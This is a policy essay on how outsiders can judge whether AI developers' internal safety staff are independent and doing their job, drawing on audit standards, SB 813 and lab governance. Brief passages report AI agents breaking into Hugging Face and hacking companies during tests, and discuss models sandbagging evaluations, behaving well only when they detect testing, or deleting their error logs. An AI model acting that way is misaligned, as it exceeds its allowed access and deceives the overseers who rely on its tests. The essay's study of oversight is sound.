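
Britain's Parliament adopted the opposite presumption for senior bankers in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, which required them to prove their own diligence. A parliamentary commission on banking standards had strongly recommended this, and the government and both financial regulators supported it, according to *A change of heart* (Venkata, 2016). *Proposals announced to change the Senior Managers and Certification Regimes*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explained that if a bank broke a rule in an area covered by a senior manager's written statement of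 responsibilities, the manager was guilty unless he satisfied the regulator that he had taken reasonable steps to avoid the breach.

The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop the reversed burden of proof. It planned to stop the provision from taking effect when the wider regime began on 7 March 2016 (quoted in Kingsley Napley, 2015). The replacement came into force on 10 May 2016 under the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations*. The reversed burden therefore applied for about nine weeks at most, and never applied if the Treasury carried out its plan. Regulators now have to show that the manager failed to take steps that were reasonable for someone in that position (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 (Commencement No. 1)*, 2016).

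In its *Bank of England Strengthening Accountability Brief*, the Building Societies Association welcomed the change because it considered the reversed burden "contrary to the notion of fair justice". Kingsley Napley thought the government had yet to make its reasons clear. Even the abandoned burden was milder than a general presumption of inadequacy, because it applied only after a breach and only to someone whose responsibility was in writing. At an AI developer, where several safety duties have no publicly named owner, outsiders would often not know who bore such a burden.

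Outside auditors face a much closer problem when they decide how far to rely on a company's own internal auditors. The international standard ISA 610 and AS 2605, which covers audits of American listed companies, both forbid relying on internal auditors without checking them. Under ISA 610, the outside auditor must evaluate whether the internal auditors are competent, whether their position in the company supports their objectivity, and whether they work systematically with quality control. If any of these is missing, the outside auditor may not use their work. AS 2605 lists evidence to consider, such as qualifications, the quality of working papers, and whether the head of internal audit has direct access to the board.

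Even if the internal auditors pass that evaluation, ISA 610 requires the outside auditor to test some of their work, including by redoing part of it. The outside auditor must do more of the audit personally where the risk of a serious misstatement is higher or the work requires more judgement, and remains solely responsible for the final opinion.

An assessor could treat an AI developer's evaluation team in the same way, by checking the evaluators' expertise and reporting line and then rerunning a sample of their tests. The assessor should rely least on the team's word for conclusions that depend heavily on judgement, such as a claim that a model could not help anyone build a weapon. Unfortunately, outsiders would most like to take these conclusions on trust. The comparison with accounting is also limited, because accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a figure is wrong, whereas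 two competent evaluators can disagree about what a test result means.

The EU AI Act creates a narrow presumption of compliance, which does not extend to how well a provider's staff do their work. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a model meets the Act's obligations so far as it conforms to a harmonised standard covering them. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 55 attaches no such presumption to codes of practice, though it lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

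### How SB 813 lost its presumption

California came close to creating a presumption for AI developers. In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, his bill on how long occupational therapists must keep records, with a plan for the state's Attorney General to designate private bodies that would certify AI models and applications (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certification would be an affirmative defence, which would defeat the claim unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

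The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), used an example to criticise shielding certified AI products from liability. A company buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee also warned that companies would have a reason not to examine certified products, because knowing about a danger could later make the harm look intentional. Certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

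McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise, but companies that only used the model would get no protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations analysed this version in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (May 2025), and the bill then stalled.

When SB 813 returned in January 2026, the presumption had been removed. The summary of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not include it, although the document's cost estimate still refers to it. In July an Assembly committee proposed a much weaker clause, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final votes on 30 August were 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's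 *CA SB813* (2026), and the governor signed the bill on 9 September.

No presumption survived in the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Act gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers do not have to hire. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the Act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, said courts could already consider a company's compliance with sound standards when deciding whether it had been careful, which is close to what the Act provides.

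Illinois legislators chose to demand evidence instead. Their SB 315, which they passed in 2026, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to assess their internal controls in detail, including how they designate and empower the senior people responsible for those controls.

### Reasons to presume adequacy, and reasons not to

Safety staff usually know more about a model than anyone who might check them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups made a related point in opposing a bill on AI auditors, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The staff's knowledge is a good reason to use their work, but it doesn't justify leaving that work untested. An outside auditor has to retest internal auditors' work even though the internal auditors know the company better. If nobody is qualified to check the safety staff, outsiders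 don't know whether the staff are doing an adequate job.

Checking is also expensive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, estimates that the investigation's AI usage alone cost about $400,000. OpenAI provided that usage for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Presuming that internal staff are doing their job would avoid this cost and the awkward dependence on the developer in cases where the staff are adequate.

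Suspicion might also deter good recruits, as Peirce feared it would with compliance officers, or make staff less candid. The Building Societies Association warned that if banks had to report every junior employee's rule breach by name, the result might be "a new culture of concealment". But asking a developer for test logs doesn't punish anyone, and it can help a good evaluator, because outsiders who never see the logs cannot tell her work from a careless colleague's.

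Commercial pressure is the most familiar reason not to presume that safety staff are doing their job. They work for a company that makes money from releases they might delay, so even conscientious people are likely to be somewhat biased towards release. Many disasters would ruin the company too, which gives it a reason to prevent them. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so its self-interest is a weak safeguard against harms far larger than that.

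Secrecy is a stronger reason not to presume that safety staff are doing their job, because outsiders would struggle to show that the presumption was false. Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge, argued in the Hindustan Times that the onus is on AI companies because only they have the models and the records. She noted that OpenAI's outside investigators had struggled to get the full dataset and could not query the model involved.

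Published documents can mislead as well. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations developers publish "maybe have not been representative" of where models had been used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. This does not show that anyone was careless, because testers often switch safeguards off for good reason, to measure what a model can do without them. But an outsider who presumed that the public safeguards also applied inside the companies would have been wrong.

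Some secrecy is legitimate, since detailed results from a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Under SB 813, verification organisations may redact their reports to the state, but must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full information for five years. Developers could make a similar compromise by showing sensitive evidence to a few trusted people instead of asking everyone to assume that it exists.

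The more severe the possible harm, the more dangerous it is to trust safety staff wrongly, though severity is not evidence that they are bad at their jobs. If outsiders presume that the staff are doing their jobs until evidence shows otherwise, they may not find out about a failure until it causes a catastrophe.

On balance, outsiders should not conclude that safety staff have neglected their duty just because the developer has published little. But anyone deciding whether to release, buy or permit a model should not count safety work that neither they nor someone they trust has examined.

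### How a safety case shifts the burden

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to produce safety cases since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator looks for faults in it. The operator may not run the installation unless the regulator accepts the argument, even if nobody has proved that the installation is dangerous.

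An AI developer might use one to argue that its model cannot give a novice meaningful help with making a biological weapon. The argument would need several supporting claims:

- the model scored below a stated level on a set of tests;
- the tests cover the steps that a novice would find hardest;
- the testers tried as hard to draw out the ability as a determined attacker would;
- the model did not deliberately underperform.

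The third claim is about the testers on staff. To support it, the developer might provide records of the prompts the testers tried, the hours they spent, and any extra training they gave the model to bring out the ability. If the developer provides nothing, the argument has a gap and the conclusion does not follow, whether or not the testers were lazy.

A safety case works only if someone competent attacks its argument and someone has the power to refuse approval. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and, in effect, presumed the adequacy it was meant to demonstrate.

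The European Code of Practice uses part of this method. Signatories must justify to the AI Office, in a report on each model, why its systemic risks are acceptable. But they can release the model without the AI Office's approval, so a weak justification does not by itself stop a launch.

### How much a clean record proves

Years without an accident are some evidence that people are doing their job, but often weaker evidence than they seem. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. The numbers that follow are invented.

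Suppose an outsider starts with an 80 per cent probability that a developer's safety staff are adequate. A year then passes with no reported incidents. The chance of such a year is 0.9 if the staff are adequate. It is still 0.7 if they are inadequate, because serious incidents are rare and weak staff may be lucky. The new probability is:

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.72 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 84 per cent

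A year without reported incidents barely changes the outsider's view because it was likely whether the staff were good or poor. Five such years would raise the probability that the staff are doing their job to about 93 per cent, but only if the staff stayed equally good or bad throughout and each year counted as separate evidence. That is doubtful when the models change every few months. Poor staff may also fail to notice incidents. If that raised their chance of a year without reports to 0.9, the same as for good staff, the clean record would not be evidence either way, and the probability would stay at 80 per cent.

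Now suppose that the outsider starts again at 80 per cent, picks one difficult release decision at random, and confirms that the staff had the release stopped on safety grounds. Adequate staff would have done this with probability 0.5, and inadequate staff with probability 0.05:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.40 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 98 per cent

This is much stronger evidence because adequate staff are ten times as likely as inadequate staff to produce it. But it is only this strong if the outsider chooses which decision to examine. Developers usually choose what to disclose, and they have strong reason to publicise a stopped release and keep quiet about risky ones that went ahead.

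Suppose the staff faced ten difficult, independent decisions that year, and the developer announces a stopped release if there was at least one. Adequate staff would almost certainly have stopped at least one. Inadequate staff would do so about 40 per cent of the time, since they have ten chances to get one right. The announcement therefore raises the probability that the staff are adequate only to about 91 per cent. If the outsider then learns that the staff stopped only that one release out of the ten, the probability falls to about 11 per cent, because adequate staff would very rarely stop so few.

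An unconfirmed announcement is weaker evidence still if a developer might describe a commercial delay as a safety decision. Suppose there was one difficult decision, and that if the staff did not stop the release, the developer had a 30 per cent chance of claiming they had. The claim would raise the probability that the staff are doing their job from 80 to about 89 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a confirmed stop.

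An investigation can be worth its cost even when the staff are probably adequate. After the single quiet year, there is still a 16 per cent chance that they are inadequate. If a $400,000 investigation would reliably find and fix the problem, it would pay for itself as long as inadequate staff would otherwise add at least $2.5 million or so to the expected harm. An added 0.25 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss would amount to that much.

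## How independent do internal safety staff need to be?

Investigators can begin with the safety staff's position in the company, which is much easier to observe than the quality of their judgement. If the executive who wants to launch a model can also dismiss the person who tests it, a reassuring test result gives outsiders weaker evidence that the model is safe, even if the tester is honest.

Independence is different from objectivity and authority. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define independence as freedom from conditions that could stop an audit team from working in an unbiased way, and objectivity as an unbiased state of mind. Authority is the power to make something happen, such as delaying a release. An engineer whose manager is desperate to launch can be objective if she still reads the test results fairly, but she isn't independent.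 A retired professor with no ties to the company is independent, but he isn't objective if he decided years ago that AI could never be dangerous. A head of safety could be both independent and objective but have no authority to do more than raise concerns by email.

Independence is the best place for an assessor to start because contracts, budgets and minutes provide evidence of it, while nobody can inspect a staff member's state of mind. However, independence doesn't guarantee good judgement.

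### Seven conditions and how to test them

Six of the conditions below concern independence: the reporting line, appointment and removal, pay, budget, access to information, and access to the board. The seventh, the power to stop a release, concerns authority. It is included because executives can easily ignore staff who have no authority, however independent they are.

Internal auditors normally report to the board on their work and to an executive, ideally the chief executive, on administration. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against arrangements such as a head of audit reporting to the chief financial officer while auditing the treasury, which that officer runs. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a head of evaluations who reports to the executive in charge of training the model. An assessor can check for such conflicts by tracing the evaluators' and the launch team's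 reporting lines up to the first manager they share. If that manager is a product executive, disputes about safety go to someone with a launch date to meet. Even the chief executive usually wants to launch products, so a separate line to the board matters.

The audit standards require the board to authorise the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. An assessor can check whether the board approved the most recent departure from a senior safety post before it took effect. The check should cover reassignments as well as dismissals, because executives could otherwise remove a safety lead they find troublesome by offering them a different job, without needing the board's approval. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without a public announcement.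 His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, disclosed on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had left the role three weeks earlier to work on healthcare. Neither account shows that OpenAI moved anyone for raising a concern, or that the board was unaware.

The standards are weaker on pay, since they only require the board to give senior management input on what the head of audit earns. Pay is a bigger problem at a developer whose staff own shares. If a head of evaluations holds $5 million of shares and expects a postponed launch to lower their value by 4 per cent, recommending the delay would cost her $200,000. An assessor can estimate what a month's delay would cost each person who advises on a release, and read their bonus criteria. The developer could reduce the conflict by paying these people more in cash and less in shares, or by having a board committee set their bonuses.

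A manager who cannot remove a safety team may still be able to weaken it by withholding resources. According to the Institute, a budget too small for auditors to fulfil their charter may impair their independence. At an AI developer, the scarce resource is often computing power. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, never received the computing power the company had promised. To test for this problem, an assessor can compare the computing time that safety staff requested before recent releases with the amount they received, and find out who settled any disagreement.

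Access to information is harder to judge because some restrictions are sensible. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to whatever their work requires, but giving more people copies of a model's weights makes theft easier. Gomez and colleagues suggest compromises such as secure rooms and time-limited, monitored sessions. They also recommend that auditors who cannot get the technical evidence they need offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. An assessor can ask for a log of safety staff's information requests, with the date and completeness of each answer. It is more revealing to ask who chooses the evidence, because an evaluator who can search the training records herself is much more independent than one who receives only what the training team selects.

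To test whether safety staff can stop a release, an assessor should find out what happens if they object and nobody else acts. If the launch goes ahead, the staff can only advise. If the launch waits until a named superior overrules them in writing, they can delay it. If nobody below the board can overrule them, they have something close to a veto. The release procedure should show which applies, and the records of the last disputed launch should show whether managers followed it.

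The power to approve releases can undermine independence, because anyone who approves a release becomes partly responsible for it and is badly placed to audit it later. The standards warn against internal auditors reviewing an area for which the head of internal audit is responsible. An internal auditor should therefore be able to alert the board to a dangerous release but shouldn't approve releases.

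Direct access to the board includes meetings without executives in the room, so a meeting where the chief executive presents the safety team's slides does not count. The standards require the board to give the head of audit opportunities for such private meetings. They also require the head of audit to tell the board the facts of any disagreement with senior management that could affect the audit team's work. An assessor can check the minutes for the dates of private meetings and ask whether safety staff can request one.

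### How much independence each role needs

Meeting every condition for every member of the safety staff would be expensive and sometimes harmful. The table suggests what four typical roles require.

| Role | What the person needs | What the person does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher embedded in a product team | A way to raise concerns above the product manager without losing pay or prospects | A separate reporting line or a veto |
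| Evaluator who tests a model before release | Control over the tests, the scoring and the wording of results, and a manager who does not own the launch | A direct reporting line to the board |
| Adviser on release decisions | Pay that does not depend on the launch, and the right to put a disagreement to the board | Distance from technical safety work |
| Internal auditor | Every condition except the power to stop a release | A part in designing or approving safeguards |

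An embedded researcher cannot have an auditor's independence, because she shares a manager and a schedule with the people building the product. This closeness can help her catch problems early. She may hear that a half-trained model has started deleting its own error logs and persuade a colleague to fix the training data that afternoon. In a separate department, she might learn about the problem from a report two months later. But her closeness to the team is also a reason for somebody else to decide whether the fix worked.

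Evaluators need more distance from the development team, especially late in development. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) notes that a model's developers often run the evaluations during training, and that their incentive to move quickly may lead them to play down a worrying result, consciously or not. Before deployment, a separate team may run "assurance evaluations" with prompts that the development team has never seen. Withholding the prompts is a simple and practical form of independence because it prevents developers from tuning the model to pass them, even unintentionally.

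### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that developers also need people who check the work of those assessing risk. Directors rely on executives for information, and those executives may tell directors only what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, while a head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust the chief risk officer's report, which may, for example, rest on a flawed method.

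He says an auditor might find, for example, that a developer skipped tests for certain abilities, relied on laboratory tests that poorly predict real-world behaviour, or let builders interpret their own results. The developer's tests may also miss a model that behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. An auditor could compare the developer's tests with those of its competitors, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. The auditor could also receive confidential reports from employees, though auditors don't typically do this.

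Schuett cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a sign of how much it matters that a board is well informed. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. But Schuett concedes it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal auditor would have changed.

The broader evidence is encouraging but indirect. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to have internal auditors in the first place, and no AI developer appeared to have an internal audit team when Schuett wrote. He names three limitations. First, audits slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. Second, senior managers often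 find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Third, few people know both auditing and AI.

The shortage of qualified people makes independence harder. The obvious recruits are the developer's own safety researchers, who would then be auditing controls they had recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a cooling-off period. The Institute's standards include one for a head of audit who temporarily takes on other duties. An independent third party must review that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so a 12-month rule would stop a former safety researcher from auditing her old team's work for about three releases.

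A developer can also hire auditors from outside. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- An **in-house** team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may suspect it of marking its own homework.
- A **co-sourced** team has an internal head who brings in outside specialists. It gains expertise and credibility, and the internal staff can keep the most sensitive material to themselves, but somebody has to coordinate the work and decide who owns each finding.
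- An **outsourced** team can start quickly and looks the most independent. It also knows the company least, requires the developer to share more secrets, and may have a conflict of interest if its firm sells consultancy to the same client.

They think co-sourcing, in which an internal head of audit can call on outside specialists, offers the most flexibility. The choice need not be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced team to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024. For AI developers, co-sourcing looks the most sensible of the three arrangements, provided the board can choose or reject the specialists, because executives may pick specialists who will agree with them.

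### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI has one safety body made up of staff and another made up of directors, and they do very differently on these tests. The staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI says the group can recommend approving a deployment or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. Leadership can reject this advice, so the group can't block a launch that leadership wants.

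An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had put all governance of its safety work under the group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired it, and the leadership rotated in one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes it harder for a chair to get too comfortable with the executives, but a chair who expects to need a new job from them within a year has a reason not to annoy them. An assessor should find out where previous chairs went next and who decided.

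The *Preparedness Framework* published that month did not name the group's members, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them ran the launches they were judging. The board should have a list of the members, and could require them to step aside from decisions about their own products.

The Safety and Security Committee is much better placed. OpenAI consists of a nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. When OpenAI reorganised itself in this form in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

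- the committee stays with the nonprofit's board and does not move to the company's;
- it can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds;
- its chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but may observe all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get;
- the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security;
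- within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety, and that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

These terms give the committee real authority and its chair good access to information. They also protect the chair from investors. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, but the chair is not one of those directors.

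The committee's independence is more doubtful. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics including a former OpenAI employee, calls the terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan. It also points out that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but that power is a weak check if the same people sit on both boards. The nonprofit must have a second director who isn't on the company's board by 28 October 2026, but even then all the other directors could sit on both.

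The critics also wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, since a few part-time directors cannot closely follow a company with thousands of employees. Without its own staff, the committee would depend on the executives it oversees to explain their decisions. Part of its remit is in a document dated 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what the committee may demand.

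Not For Private Gain also argues, less convincingly, that the nonprofit's financial interest in the company could bias the committee towards speed. The nonprofit owned 26 per cent of the company and would receive extra shares if the company's share value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. That target requires growth of about 17 per cent a year, so delaying one model by a month should hardly affect it, while a disaster could make it unreachable. The shares would also go to the nonprofit, not to its directors. A director's own financial ties to OpenAI would be a more serious conflict.

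Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. A committee could use its power privately, so the lack of public examples does not prove him right. An assessor with access to the minutes could look for a safeguard or delay that the committee demanded and leadership had not proposed. If the minutes show none over several years of difficult releases, Weissman is probably right. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision, which would make this check much easier.

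### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic divides similar work among a Responsible Scaling Officer, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. As Schuett described it in 2024, the Trust could elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the board had to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so an assessor should check these powers against the current version.

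The Trust can influence a release only indirectly, through its power to choose directors. If the trustees disapproved of an imminent launch, they could replace a director, but the new board might not act in time. OpenAI's committee can order a halt itself. The Trust could still be the more independent of the two if its members had no other role at Anthropic and no shares in it. An assessor should also ask who appoints the trustees, whether they have their own advisers, and whether Anthropic must tell them about a safety dispute before the launch or only afterwards.

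The Responsible Scaling Officer's independence depends heavily on what other job the officer does. An officer who also leads research would be judging models that their own teams had built, and a founder might own enough shares to lose a lot of money from any delay. But a founder is also hard to fire, and colleagues readily take a founder seriously. An assessor should check whether the board must approve the officer's removal and whether the officer can go to the board or the Trust without the chief executive's permission.

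Anthropic has an internal team explicitly assigned to demonstrate how the company's alignment strategies could fail. These employees are not independent of the company, but their job is to find faults, so a critical report counts as success. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic also had METR, an outside evaluator, review its analysis of sabotage risk.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

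The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried a different way of making company staff independent. It authorises some Boeing employees to certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. These employees know the designs far better than most government inspectors could. Their authority comes from the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led to severe criticism of the arrangement.

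An official mandate gives internal safety staff authority but does not by itself make them independent. A Boeing engineer who refuses to certify a part on the FAA's behalf may still depend on a Boeing manager for a pay rise. An assessor would therefore need to know who ranks the engineers for promotion and layoffs, and whether they can call the FAA without asking a manager first. The assessor could also use a confidential survey to find out whether anyone has pressed the engineers to change a finding and whether they would be afraid to report such pressure.

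AI safety staff have no comparable mandate under SB 53 or the European code. If a regulator gave them one, it would also have to protect their pay and jobs, or the most conscientious of them would suffer for using it.

### Should safety be everyone's job?

All of these conditions assume that a developer should have separate safety staff. Some people think this separation is a mistake. A safety department often sees a product only after engineers have made the important choices, and it can object to the design but not change it. Engineers may also stop thinking about dangers that seem to belong to another department. On this view, it is better to make everyone responsible for safety, as in car factories where any worker can stop the assembly line.

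Former OpenAI employees have given some support to the complaint about influence. One told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Another said that safety procedures were so siloed that even employees could not tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. In 2025 OpenAI spread its preparedness work across several teams but kept the Safety Advisory Group at the centre. By December it was recruiting a new head of preparedness.

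When responsibility is shared, nobody in particular has to challenge a decision. A factory worker who sees a loose bolt can stop the production line, but many of an AI model's risks only become visible when someone puts several teams' findings together. Suppose five teams each examine their own part of a release, and each accepts a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. Nobody has decided that this combined risk is acceptable, even though each team has acted reasonably by its own standard.

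Somebody also has to object when objecting is unpleasant. If 300 people share responsibility for a launch, each can assume that a colleague with more expertise or less to lose will speak up. A named person whose job is to challenge the launch cannot easily assume this, and an assessor can later check whether they did that job.

The complaint that safety departments lack influence is a good reason to involve them earlier and give them more authority, but not to abolish them. A developer can expect every engineer to build carefully and report problems while also employing a few people whose pay and career prospects do not depend on approving its work.

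## How does an assessor test whether oversight was carried out?

A separate reporting line and secure pay make it easier for safety staff to object, but an assessor still has to find out whether they did. American prosecutors have a similar problem when a company under investigation points to its compliance department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions to ask:

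- Is the compliance programme well designed?
- Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to function effectively?
- Does it work in practice?

The answers can affect whether prosecutors charge the company and how large a penalty they seek. The department revises this guidance every few years, so an assessor should check for an edition later than September 2024.

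These questions suit AI safety staff with little change. An assessor who has checked the staff's independence and authority has already answered most of the question about resources and power. Auditors call the other two matters design effectiveness, which is whether a control would manage the risk if staff followed it as written, and operating effectiveness, which is whether staff did follow it as written throughout the period. The main difference is that prosecutors arrive after a suspected crime, which tells them where to look. An assessor often arrives when nothing has visibly gone wrong, and therefore needs a procedure:

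1. Fix the duty and the period.
2. List every decision that the duty covered.
3. Test the design of the controls.
4. Test whether staff operated them.
5. Repeat some of the staff's work.
6. Interview staff privately.
7. Grade the findings.
8. Return later to check that the company fixed them.

### Fixing the duty and listing the decisions

The assessor needs a statement of duty that is specific enough to test, such as "From January to June, the head of evaluations had to test each new model for help with biological weapons before staff outside the research group could use it." "The alignment team was responsible for safety" is too vague. The assessor should take the wording from the safety framework, job descriptions and board delegations in force at the time, because companies change them. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research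 and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It would be unfair to judge an earlier decision against a threshold that the staff did not yet have.

The assessor should build the list of decisions from records that the safety team does not keep, such as deployment logs, access permissions and bills for computing time, and then compare it with the team's files. The team's own log won't include decisions that bypassed the team. Suppose the deployment system shows that 14 models became available to employees in six months, and the safety team has files on 11. There may be a good explanation for the other three, and some might be minor variants that an earlier test covered, but the assessor should ask for a record written at the time that says so.

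The list should also include decisions that nobody announced, such as closing an alert, shortening a test or granting an exception to an access rule.

### Testing the design, then the operation

The assessor tests a control's design by imagining that everyone follows it perfectly and asking what could still go wrong. Suppose a rule requires the safety committee to see the evaluation results before every release. If engineers keep training the model until the last week, the committee can follow the rule and still approve a version that nobody has tested. Whoever wrote the rule is responsible for that gap. Evaluators who followed it may have done what the company asked, although a capable evaluator would probably notice and report the gap.

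To test whether a control operated, the assessor looks for evidence that staff carried it out every time and on time. For the committee, this would mean minutes dated before each launch, proof that members received the full results, and signs that somebody read them. A control that staff followed for only nine months out of twelve was not effective for the year. The assessor pays particular attention to holidays and launch weeks, since staff are most likely to skip steps when they are away or rushed.

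If nobody has used an oversight power, an assessor can examine its design but not how it works in practice. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. An assessor can test some controls by attacking them. METR staff did this with internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new weaknesses.

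### How many records to check

There can be hundreds of routine reviews, so an assessor usually has to examine a sample. Suppose staff skipped 10 per cent of the required reviews. Each required review picked at random then has a 90 per cent chance of having been completed, so a random sample of 29 would miss every skipped review about 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹).

In general, if staff skipped a proportion *p* of the reviews, a sample of *n* misses them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Smaller problems need much larger samples:

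| Share of reviews skipped | Sample needed to keep the chance of missing them all to about 5 per cent |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |

If an assessor samples 29 required reviews and finds that staff did all of them, that is good evidence that staff skipped fewer than about one review in ten, but not that they skipped none. A team that skipped 20 of 500 reviews would still have a fair chance of passing.

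The calculation also assumes that the assessor chooses the records at random and can recognise a skipped review. If staff later filled in convincing forms for half of the reviews they had skipped, only 5 per cent of the records would look wrong, and a sample of 29 would include none of them about 23 per cent of the time.

An assessor should examine every major release rather than a sample, because there are few of them and each matters a lot. If a developer makes six in a year and skips the safety review for one, an assessor who picks three at random has a 50 per cent chance of missing it.

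### Repeating the work and interviewing staff

To repeat an evaluation, the assessor runs the same test on the same version of the model, has a new grader mark a sample of the answers without seeing the original marks, and recalculates the score from the raw data. A small difference may be due to chance. If the original score was 40 per cent and a competent outsider gets 75 per cent after an afternoon of better prompting, the evaluators did not try hard enough to find out what the model could do. This check is possible only if the developer kept the version it tested, and it cannot show that the evaluators chose the right test.

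Interviews with employees can reveal things that are missing from the written records. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, then sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and also let METR contact other employees. METR reports that it managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

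A single interview is weak evidence. If one employee in five knew about a buried test result and would admit it, one interviewee chosen at random would have a 20 per cent chance of revealing it, while ten would have about an 89 per cent chance. Volunteers may be unusually contented or unusually angry, so the assessor should choose most of the interviewees, and include junior graders and people who have left the company.

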